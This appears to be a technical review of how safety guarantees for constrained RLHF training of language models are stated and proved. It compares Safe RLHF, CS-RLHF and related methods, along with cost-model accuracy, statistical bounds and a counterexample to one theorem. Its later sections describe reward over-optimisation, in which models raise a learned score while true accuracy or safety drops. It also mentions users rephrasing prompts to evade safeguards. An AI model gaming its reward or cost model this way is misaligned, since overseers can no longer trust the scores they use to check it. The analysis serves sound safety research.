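# Certifying the safety of constrained language models: fixed penalties, statistical tests and formal verification

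## What a safety guarantee for a language model has to state

A safety certificate for a language model states a bound on the model's unsafe behaviour and the assumptions its proof depends on. The bound may concern how often the model gives harmful answers, or how high its answers score on average on some measure of harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes work towards AI systems that meet their specification (the precise statement of the property to be proved) either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has a stricter definition, which requires a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies its specification with respect to a world model, a description of how the system's surroundings behave. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the world model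 can be just a description of which prompts people will send.

Most developers pursue safety through training rather than proof. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the network scores highly. Newer methods add a limit on a learned harm score, and some papers claim that the result is certifiably safe. Whether that claim holds depends on exactly which quantity is bounded, and stating this precisely requires some notation.

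### The policy, the scores and the reference model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

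A model with weights $\theta$ defines a policy $\pi_\theta$, which is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. If the first token is "No" with probability 0.9 and the end-of-response marker then follows with probability 0.5, the one-word answer "No" has probability 0.45. The remaining 0.55 is spread over an enormous number of other responses, some of them harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the probability of a harmful answer as rarely exactly zero, though it may be extremely small.

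Prompts come from a distribution $\mathcal D$, written $x\sim\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ yields cooking questions 99% of the time and questions about poisons 1% of the time, the model's behaviour on poisons has a weight of 1% in any average over $\mathcal D$.

One trained network, the reward model $r(x,y)$, scores how helpful a response is, and another, the cost model $c(x,y)$, scores how harmful it is. The usual way to train a reward model assumes that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so they would prefer an answer that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why one score is not enough with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and the other starts to give advice. The advice is both more helpful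 and more harmful, so it should get the higher reward and the higher cost.

A cost limit of 0.5 means different things for different cost models, because the scale is a design choice. Dai and colleagues train their cost model to give unsafe responses positive values and safe ones negative values. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1.

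The last ingredient is the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. In the first round of Safe RLHF it was Alpaca-7B, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Training charges the policy for drifting away from the reference, and the measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

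A weight $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference gives a token probability 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the log ratio is about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Dai and colleagues used, producing that token lowers the policy's reward by 0.069 points. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that maximising the reward alone tends to make responses worse, which is why the penalty is used. The penalty does not make a policy safe by itself. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the Safe RLHF evaluation set harmful, and a policy that stays close to such a reference gives harmful answers at a similar rate.

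### The constrained problem and the Safe RLHF solution

Write $J_R(\theta)$ for the average reward and $J_C(\theta)$ for the average cost, both over prompts from $\mathcal D$ and responses from $\pi_\theta$, and $K(\theta)$ for the KL divergence averaged over prompts. The problem is then

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)-\beta K(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d.$$

The expected-cost constraint is $J_C(\theta)\le d$, where $d$ is the threshold. The violation is the amount by which $J_C(\theta)$ exceeds $d$, or zero if it does not.

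Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They found that standard reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they required only that the average cost be at most zero. This requirement is much weaker. Because costs can be negative, a single response scored −20 offsets ten responses scored +2, and the average over all eleven is exactly zero although ten of them are unsafe.

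To solve the problem they turned the constraint into a price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which moves during training:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\bigl[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,(J_C(\theta)-d)\bigr]$$

Training alternates between two steps. One changes the weights $\theta$ to raise reward and lower cost at the current price. The other changes the price according to how far the average cost stands from the limit:

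$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\bigl(J_C(\theta_k)-d\bigr)$$

Dai and colleagues define $J_C$ as the average cost *plus* $d$, so their $d$ has the opposite sign from the one used here. In the notation used here, their limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. In the second round, $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and the step size $\alpha$ was 0.04. If the average cost is then −1, it is 2 points above the limit, so $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.04 and $\lambda$ goes to about 0.52. If the average cost is −5, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.48. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive but also makes a small $\lambda$ slow to recover, because the step shrinks as $\lambda$ does.

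The KL charge enters this scheme in a slightly unexpected way. Dai and colleagues subtract it from the reward, add it to the cost, and then divide the combined signal by $1+\lambda$. Leaving aside the clipping that their training algorithm applies, what the policy learns from is

$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

As the harm penalty $\lambda$ rises, the pull towards the reference keeps the same strength, but helpfulness counts for less of the score, falling from half at $\lambda=1$ to a fifth at $\lambda=4$.

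As engineering, it worked. After three rounds the share of harmful answers on the evaluation set had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also trained with seven constant weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well on helpfulness and harmlessness together. (Those weights charged for every unit of cost. The fixed penalty of later work charges only for the violation, so this comparison does not count against it.)

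But 2.45% is a measurement on one collection of prompts. The multiplier changes with a moving average of recent costs, training stops at some step, and Dai and colleagues then chose among the saved versions of the model with the help of a small human evaluation. Nothing in this procedure proves that the chosen version satisfies the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues also criticize Safe RLHF because it gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within its limit.

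### Questions every certificate has to settle

A safety guarantee has to name its oracle, the fixed procedure that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues allow the oracle to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which computes guaranteed bounds on the answers to one prompt, requires a deterministic oracle, which always gives the same response the same verdict. One of its oracles flags any response that contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus. A response that leaks only addresses outside this list passes, so no bound computed with this oracle counts it as harmful.

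A learned oracle makes mistakes, but its error rate can also be bounded. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) reports useful error bounds for safety classifiers from as few as 792 labelled examples, provided the fine-tuning was very compact. For classifiers fine-tuned with standard LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices, the bounds were all vacuous (true, but ruling nothing out), even with about 300,000 examples. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a framework for statistical tests with imperfect judges, warns that a certificate is relative to its calibration data and reflects any biases the annotators had.

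A safety guarantee has to state which prompts it covers. It may cover a single prompt, every prompt in a precisely described set, or a prompt drawn at random from a distribution. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts after release follow the same distribution as the prompts in the test, and they name ways this can fail, such as users rephrasing a request to get past the safeguards. In the earlier example, suppose the model's cost is 0 on cooking questions and 1 on poison questions. When poison questions make up 1% of traffic, the average cost is 0.01. If their share grows to 20%, the average cost rises to 0.20 even though the model hasn't changed.

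A safety guarantee has to state whether it bounds an average, a probability or every response. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. A bound on the average sometimes implies a bound on a probability. If costs cannot be negative, for example, Markov's inequality implies that when the average cost is at most 0.1, at most 20% of responses have a cost of 0.5 or more. If costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, the average alone gives no such limit. A claim about every response is far stronger than a claim about an average or a probability, and it is usually false for a model that gives some probability to nearly any string of text.

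A safety guarantee estimated from samples has to state its confidence, because a lucky sample can make the bound wrong. If 1,000 sampled answers to one prompt include no harmful ones, the exact binomial interval that Nazeri and colleagues use puts the probability of harm at no more than about 0.53%, with 99% confidence. The 99% is how often such intervals would contain the true probability if the sampling were repeated, not the share of answers that are safe. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to 0.1, which allows their method to return an unsafe model in up to one run in ten.

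A safety guarantee has to state which weights and decoding settings it covers. Decoding turns token probabilities into text, and its best-known setting is temperature. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers from one model to one prompt and saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. Safe RLHF trained its policy at temperature 1.2, but its published plots of reward against cost show answers from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The two settings produce different distributions over responses, so a limit that holds for one may not hold for the other. Wadhwa and colleagues set a good example by stating that their bounds hold for the verified weights and the prompts studied, at temperature 1, up to a maximum response length and within a stated tolerance. Any further fine-tuning produces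 new weights, which the certificate does not cover.

### Four kinds of claim

Published guarantees fall into four groups. The sentences below give an example of each, with invented numbers, as if all four concerned the same product.

- A theorem about the ideal optimum: "Any policy that exactly maximises this training objective has an average cost of at most 0.11." Pandit and colleagues prove a result of this form for a sufficiently large fixed penalty.
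- A statistical guarantee about a trained model: "With 95% confidence, this model's average cost on prompts from this source is at most 0.10." Chittepu and colleagues aim at this.
- A sound bound on the answers to one prompt, meaning one that is never wrong though it may be loose: "With these weights at temperature 1, the probability of a harmful answer to this prompt lies between 0.002 and 0.03." Wadhwa and colleagues compute such intervals.
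- A proof over a set of inputs: "For every input in this region, the safety filter's score stays above its blocking threshold." Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for proofs of this type in the last hidden layer of three filters, and found a counterexample in every box-shaped region they checked.

Each sentence can be true when the others are false. Training uses finite data and a finite number of steps, so the resulting model may be far from the optimum that the theorem describes. A model can also pass the statistical test without being optimal for any objective. Passing is weak evidence about any particular prompt, because a prompt that makes up a ten-thousandth of the traffic and gets an answer of cost 1 every time adds only 0.0001 to the average. The interval for that prompt does not apply to a paraphrase of it. A proof that a filter blocks everything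 inside a region does not establish what the language model does with a prompt outside it, or how much of the real traffic falls inside.

The main dispute is over which of these should be called a certificate. Proponents of fixed-penalty training, such as Pandit and colleagues, call its result certifiable because of the theorem about the optimum. Verification researchers, such as Nazeri and colleagues, hold that such training makes harm rarer without guaranteeing its absence, and they reserve the term "certification" for checks on the finished model.

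The camps overlap somewhat. Wadhwa and colleagues, who are firmly in the verification camp, list safety "by construction", through a model's design or training, as one place to seek a formal guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* admits proofs, probabilistic bounds and even asymptotic guarantees, but its definition requires the guarantee to be about the AI system. A theorem about an optimum meets that requirement only once someone has shown how close the trained model comes to the optimum. The verification researchers therefore have the better case on how to use the word "guarantee", though the theorem may still be a good reason to train one way rather than another.

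## Choosing the constraint and building the cost model

Most constrained training limits the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still give many harmful answers. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold $d$ is 0.4. A policy that answers 40% of prompts with maximally harmful text, at a cost of 1, and the rest harmlessly, at a cost of 0, has an average cost of 0.4, so it complies. Pandit and colleagues treat costs below 0.5 as safe. By that standard, a policy could give unsafe answers to 80% of prompts, each at a cost of 0.5, and still comply if its other answers had a cost of 0.

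A threshold of 0.4 is realistic. Pandit and colleagues list training thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5. Their costs cannot be negative, so these values presumably follow Safe RLHF's reversed sign convention and correspond to cost limits of 0.4 and 0.5.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for very safe answers offsetting harmful ones in an average. In its experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of Safe RLHF training.

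### What other constraints rule out

One alternative is to limit the probability of harm, $\Pr(c(x,y)\ge t)\le\delta$, where a response counts as harmful if its cost $c(x,y)$ is at least $t$. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes this limit, known as a chance constraint, for fine-tuning language models. If every response at or above $t$ is given a new cost of 1 and every other response a new cost of 0, the average new cost is the probability of harm, so a method that trains on average cost can also train on this constraint. However, the training signal is coarser. With $t=0.5$, lowering a response's original cost from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves its new cost at 1.

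A safety team might want to limit the cost of every response, so that $c(x,y)\le d$ for all prompts and responses. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, limit the average cost instead, as Safe RLHF did, because the per-response problem is hard to solve with neural networks. Training can only make harmful responses rarer, and the per-response limit is violated if even one has nonzero probability. Pandit and colleagues reject this limit because training would focus on the single worst violation and become brittle.

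Rectified policy optimization comes close to a per-response limit by penalizing each response for its own excess, $\max(c-d,0)$, so that a safe answer can't offset a harmful one. In the earlier example of one response at −20 and ten at +2, the average excess over a limit of 0 is about 1.8, even though the average cost is within the limit. The average excess reaches zero only if every response complies, and in the experiments a few responses per batch were still unsafe at the end. The per-response penalty is therefore a good training signal, but it doesn't support a claim about every response.

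Another option is to control the tail, meaning the most harmful responses. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses stays at or below. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ of responses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q(q)\,dq$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, this is the average over the worst tenth. Papers define $\alpha$ differently. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), it is the worst-case fraction itself, so 0.1 there corresponds to 0.9 here. That method trains one policy, and the user chooses $\alpha$ each time the model runs. A certificate for such a model has to specify $\alpha$ as well as the temperature.

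The table applies the four constraints to three invented policies.

| Requirement | Cost 1 on 40% of responses, 0 on the rest | Cost 1 on 1% of responses, 0 on the rest | Cost 0.45 on every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.4 | met (0.40) | met (0.01) | broken (0.45) |
| Cost of 0.5 or more on at most 5% of responses | broken (40%) | met (1%) | met (0%) |
| Every response at most 0.4 | broken | broken | broken |
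| Average over the worst tenth at most 0.4 | broken (1.00) | met (0.10) | broken (0.45) |

The middle policy passes every constraint except the per-response limit, yet at a million answers a day it would produce 10,000 maximally harmful ones. Even a better kind of constraint needs a strict threshold. The probability of harm is the easiest quantity to interpret in a certificate, because a reader can convert it into an expected number of harmful answers without knowing how the cost scale works.

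### Comparing whole cost distributions

All of these constraints require someone to pick a line or a tail. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to avoid this by comparing the entire cost distribution of the trained policy with that of the reference model. They use first-order stochastic dominance. Write $C_\theta$ for the cost of a random response from the trained policy and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the cost of one from the reference. The goal is

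$$\Pr(C_\theta>t)\le\Pr(C_{\mathrm{ref}}>t)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

For any cost threshold, the trained policy exceeds it no more often than the reference does. Equivalently, $Q_\theta(q)\le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$. Dominance is a strong condition, but it is relative to the reference. Only 55% of the reference model's responses in these experiments were safe, so dominance alone would allow a policy with 45% unsafe responses.

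Two distributions often cross, in which case neither dominates. The method, called RAD, therefore trains on a softer requirement:

$$\int_0^1\max\bigl(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\bigr)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

This requirement adds up the improvements over the reference and ignores any deterioration. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 0, while the trained policy has a cost of −20 on 60% of responses and +5 on the other 40%. The improvements add up to 0.6 × 20 = 12, which satisfies the requirement with $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments, even though 40% of the responses are worse than anything the reference writes.

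Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They show that the average cost falls by at least $\kappa$ minus the total deterioration, and report that the deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training. Anyone relying on dominance has to check the deterioration on the trained model.

Weighting the quantiles lets the method control different measures of risk. Equal weights control the average cost, and weights on only the top tenth control $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}$. Suitable weights can control any spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the cost quantiles whose weights never decrease as the cost rises. In the example above, weights on the top tenth would expose the problem, because the trained policy shows no improvement there.

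To train the policy, the algorithm samples two responses per prompt, scores them with the cost model and computes the quantiles of their costs. It compares these with the reference's quantiles using a smoothed form of optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. Each response then gets credit for every cost quantile that its own cost does not exceed. A multiplier sets the weight of this credit relative to reward, and the algorithm adjusts it during training, as in Safe RLHF.

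Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with reward and cost models trained on the BeaverTails preference data. The reference had an average cost of about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match $\kappa=10$. Averaged over three training runs, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe. RAD's average was 97% with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights and 88% with weights around a single quantile, and the last two varied widely between runs. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a better tail but a worse average cost, and its answers won fewer comparisons scored by the reward model.

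Those percentages came from the same cost model used in training, so they are of little use for detecting its errors. A more independent test used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The version with weights that rise exponentially towards the tail did better, being less harmful in 28.0% and more harmful in 19.9%. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, being less harmful in 38.0% and more harmful in 39.8%. This is modest evidence that giving more weight to the tail helps on unfamiliar prompts.

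### Training on comparisons or on labels

Every constraint so far depends on the cost model, and there are two common ways to train one. The pairwise way uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same assumption that Safe RLHF makes for helpfulness. People say which of two responses is more harmful, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful response. Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons alone can't say where safe ends and unsafe begins. For a reward model this hardly matters. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a score that is off by a constant still ranks outputs correctly. For a cost model with a threshold it matters a lot, because the constant decides which policies comply.

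Safe RLHF therefore adds a safe or unsafe label for each response. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the extra loss terms as $-\log\sigma(s_w\,c(x,y_w))-\log\sigma(s_l\,c(x,y_l))$, where $c$ is the modeled cost and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. These terms push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

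The other way is to train a classifier on absolute labels instead of comparisons. In Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), Pandit and colleagues label each response $t=0$ for safe or $t=1$ for unsafe and minimise the usual classification loss, $-t\log c-(1-t)\log(1-c)$. If the classifier is well calibrated, a cost of $c=0.3$ means a 30% chance that an annotator would label the response unsafe, and the average cost estimates the share of unsafe responses. The cost doesn't measure severity, so a recipe for a nerve agent and a tip on picking locks can both get a cost near 1.

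Pandit and colleagues argue that the pairwise way is flawed at its root, and the June 2026 version of their paper supports this with a toy example. Response $y_1$ is very safe and has a cost $C_1=-0.9$. Response $y_2$ is also labelled safe, but annotators always rank it as more harmful than $y_1$. An unsafe response $y_3$ has a high cost and plays no further part. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the part of the loss that depends on the cost of $y_2$ is

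$$\mathcal L(C_2)=-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

The comparisons pull $C_2$ up and the labels pull it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point:

$$\frac{N}{K}=\sigma(C_2)\bigl(1+e^{C_2-C_1}\bigr)$$

At $C_2=0.1$, just above the threshold for unsafe, the right-hand side is $0.525\times3.72\approx1.95$. $K$ responses form $N=K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so $N/K=(K-1)/2$, which is 2 when $K=5$. With five responses, the minimum is therefore slightly above 0.1, and the cost model would classify a safe response as unsafe. With four responses, the minimum is about −0.12, which is on the safe side of the threshold.

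The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions do most of the work.

- The example fixes $C_1$ at −0.9. At −2 instead, five responses give $C_2\approx-0.52$, and it takes ten to cross the line. If $C_1$ can move freely, the conflict disappears, because costs such as −20 and −10 satisfy both the ranking and the labels almost perfectly. Limits on the size of the scores would bring some of the conflict back.
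- All the comparisons are between $y_2$ and $y_1$, and all go the same way. Comparisons with the unsafe $y_3$ would pull $C_2$ down.
- The example counts labels once per response and comparisons once per pair. In the Safe RLHF loss as given above, every comparison brings the labels of both its responses. The number of labels on $y_2$ then grows as fast as the number of comparisons, $N/K$ stays at 1, and the minimum is at −0.45, which is safe.

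The most serious problem is that the example only shows that comparisons can overwhelm labels under one particular weighting, which Safe RLHF does not appear to use. A second worked example in the paper puts the safe response where Safe RLHF puts the more harmful one. It therefore reports a pairwise loss of 11.7 even though the scores are in the right order. With the responses in the positions Safe RLHF defines, the loss is about 0.03.

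### How accurate the cost models are

The measurements are better evidence for absolute labels. Pandit and colleagues retrained their kind of cost model on the Safe RLHF training data and tested it on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test set, 466 labelled safe and 534 unsafe. The old cost model accepted only 44 of the safe responses and none of the unsafe ones, while the new one accepted 444 safe responses and 8 unsafe ones.

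An old model that rejects 422 of 466 safe responses is a poor guide for training, but counts at one cut-off can't show why. Its scores might rank responses badly, or they might rank them well but have the zero cut-off in the wrong place. In the second case, moving the cut-off would correct many of the errors without retraining.

This comparison also used a related model rather than the cost model that trained the CS-RLHF policy. That cost model started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open chat model, and was trained on 2,500 labelled prompt–response pairs. On a held-out test of 48 items, it caught all 21 unsafe responses and accepted 26 of the 27 safe ones. With only 21 unsafe responses, this is weak evidence of a low miss rate, and the true rate could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence.

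A third test used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. The score weights correct results on the harmless prompts at 0.7 and those on the harmful prompts at 0.3.

| Judge | Score on Safe RLHF's answers | Score on CS-RLHF's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| New cost model | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Human verdict | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The new cost model scores higher than the human judges, so the score can't measure agreement with them. On CS-RLHF's answers to harmless prompts, the model counted 241 as correct and the humans 225, so they disagreed on at least 16. Oddly, the old model flags nearly everything but got only 14 of 200 right on Safe RLHF's answers to harmful prompts. Probably a result on these prompts counts as correct when the cost model accepts the answer as a safe refusal. If so, both parts of the score reward acceptance,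 and a cost model that accepted everything would score 1. XSTest would then be good evidence that the new model has stopped reacting to keywords, but no evidence that it catches harm.

The most relevant test used answers from the trained policy. Out of 1,000 answers, the cost model accepted 898, and human reviewers judged 56 of those unsafe. Even if all 102 rejected answers were unsafe, the model missed 56 of 158 unsafe answers, so its miss rate was at least 35%. On the Safe RLHF test set, the retrained version missed 1.5%. The gap has several possible causes because the prompts, labels and training data all differ, but a certificate should rely on the test that resembles deployment.

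The labels deserve scrutiny too. A small in-house team produced them, and one expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the roughly 3,680 examples in the full dataset. Annotators compared their judgments on overlapping subsets and settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper's description of this process doesn't include a disagreement rate. They labelled a response unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose. In one example, the user asks how citizens in a dystopian novel might smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer mentions secret codes, private networks and the Tor browser. The team labelled the answer unsafe and the cost model scored it 0.994, but many novelists would disagree with that label, and a regulator might too.

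Misses matter more once the score defines harm, because the certificate then counts the missed responses as safe. Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful, the cost model misses 1.5% of them (eight in 534), and training removes the rest. About 1.5% of the remaining responses are then harmful, but the measured rate of harm is zero.

### How cost-model error carries into the guarantee

Let $c^*$ be the true cost and $c$ the learned one, on the same scale. Suppose that under the trained policy the learned cost is too low by at most $a$ on average. Since averages add,

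$$J_{C^*}(\theta)=J_C(\theta)+\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[c^*(x,y)-c(x,y)\bigr]\le J_C(\theta)+a.$$

The true average cost is at most the certified value plus $a$. In the test with 1,000 answers, we can count each answer the cost model rejected as a cost of 1 and each answer it accepted as 0. The model rejected 10.2% of the answers and accepted another 5.6% that people judged unsafe, so the true rate of harm in that sample was at most 15.8%. This bound holds however the policy was trained, and adding $a$ is the simplest way to correct a certificate that relies on an imperfect score.

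The average $a$ is taken over the *trained* policy's responses, but developers usually measure accuracy on older responses. In their analysis of answer selection, Pandit and colleagues assume a bound $\varepsilon$ on the mean squared error under the reference model. If the coverage number $M$ is the average of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the trained policy's responses, then the average error under the trained policy is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon M}$. When $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the policy hasn't changed, $M=1$ and the bound is 0.1. If training favours previously rare responses and $M$ rises to 25, the bound is 0.5, which is nearly useless for a cost between 0 and 1.

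Du and colleagues prove a bound on the violation in which these errors appear explicitly. The bound shrinks as people label more responses and as the preference data cover more of what the policies write. It also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ responses of ten tokens. The theorem therefore shows where the errors enter, but it won't produce a number for a real model. To improve coverage, Du and colleagues collect new preference data during training, in regions that the existing data miss.

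Training against a score can also enlarge $a$, because it changes which responses the model writes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that as the response distribution moves, the learned score has to extrapolate to new responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two have a probability of 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but a flaw in the learned reward gives it the highest score. The flaw hardly matters at first, and the average acceptability is 0.74. As optimisation gets stronger, the policy concentrates on the third response, and the average falls towards 0.4.

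*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. In a medical task in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score and a separate "gold" score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out questions while its training reward climbed and its answers became longer and more lawyerly. In an early phase of that training, accuracy on a smaller set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, although the KL divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007. Staying close to the reference model therefore does not prove that the score is still accurate.

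These experiments concern rewards, and a cost limit works a little differently. A penalty that applies only above the threshold has no effect once the measured average cost is within the limit. But training still favours higher rewards, and reward models often rate harmful advice as helpful. The responses with the best learned scores are then detailed, harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

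Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that training on an imperfect score can still bring steady improvement, depending on how the score's errors relate to the behaviour that training favours. For example, if a cost model underestimates every cost by exactly 0.1, $a$ is 0.1 before and after training. The human review of CS-RLHF is mildly reassuring. Answers that the new cost model accepted but people judged unsafe made up 7.2% of the Safe RLHF policy's output and 5.6% of the CS-RLHF policy's, even though only the CS-RLHF policy had trained against that cost model.

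The practical solution is to measure $a$ again after training, using human labels on fresh responses from the final policy. Retraining the cost model on those labels should also help, but $a$ must then be measured again because the learned cost has changed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. High-confidence tests such as the one Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2025 check the learned cost, so $a$ has to be added to their bounds too.

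## Setting a fixed penalty and proving a bound on the violation

Once there is a cost model, someone has to decide how much reward a policy loses when its average cost is over the limit. Safe RLHF adjusts that price throughout training. Pandit and colleagues choose it in advance and charge only for the violation. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(J_C(\theta)-d,\,0\bigr).$$

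With $\lambda=20$ and $d=0.4$, a policy with an average cost of 0.45 loses one point of average reward, and a policy at 0.35 loses nothing. Because $\lambda$ is fixed, the objective stays the same throughout training, and we can prove properties of its maximum, though only in terms of the learned cost and not the true cost.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $V(\pi)$ be the violation of a policy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest average reward among those that meet the limit, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the penalised objective. Pandit and colleagues assume that every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. They claim in their theorem that $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much reward as $\pi^*$, and that $V(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon$ whenever $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

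The claim about reward takes one line:

$$J_R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_R(\hat\pi)-\lambda V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_R(\pi^*)-\lambda V(\pi^*)\;=\;J_R(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because the penalty is never negative, the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised objective, and the third because $\pi^*$ has no violation. This part is correct, but the result is weaker than it sounds because $\hat\pi$ may earn its extra reward by breaking the limit.

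The proof bounds the violation by contradiction. Suppose $V(\hat\pi)>\varepsilon$. Then the penalty is more than $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at least $R_{\max}$. No policy's reward can exceed $R_{\max}$, so the penalised score of $\hat\pi$ is below zero. But $\pi^*$ incurs no penalty, so its penalised score is $J_R(\pi^*)$, which the proof assumes is at least zero. So $\pi^*$ would score higher than $\hat\pi$, which is impossible.

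The theorem's assumptions don't guarantee the "at least zero". They require only that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, so $J_R(\pi^*)$ can be as low as $-R_{\max}$. A negative average is not unusual, because the zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary. Du and colleagues report average rewards as low as −12.3 for models they trained under a cost limit, as scored by a reward model released with Safe RLHF.

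A case with one prompt and two possible responses shows that the theorem is false as stated. The harmful response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The safe one has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, so $R_{\max}=1$. Set $d=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.6$. The theorem asks for a $\lambda$ of at least 1.667, so take 1.67. A policy that gives the harmful response with probability $p$ has an average reward of $2p-1$ and an average cost of $p$, and its penalised score is

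$$2p-1-1.67p=0.33p-1.$$

This is largest at $p=1$, so the optimum gives the harmful response every time. Its violation is 1, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.6.

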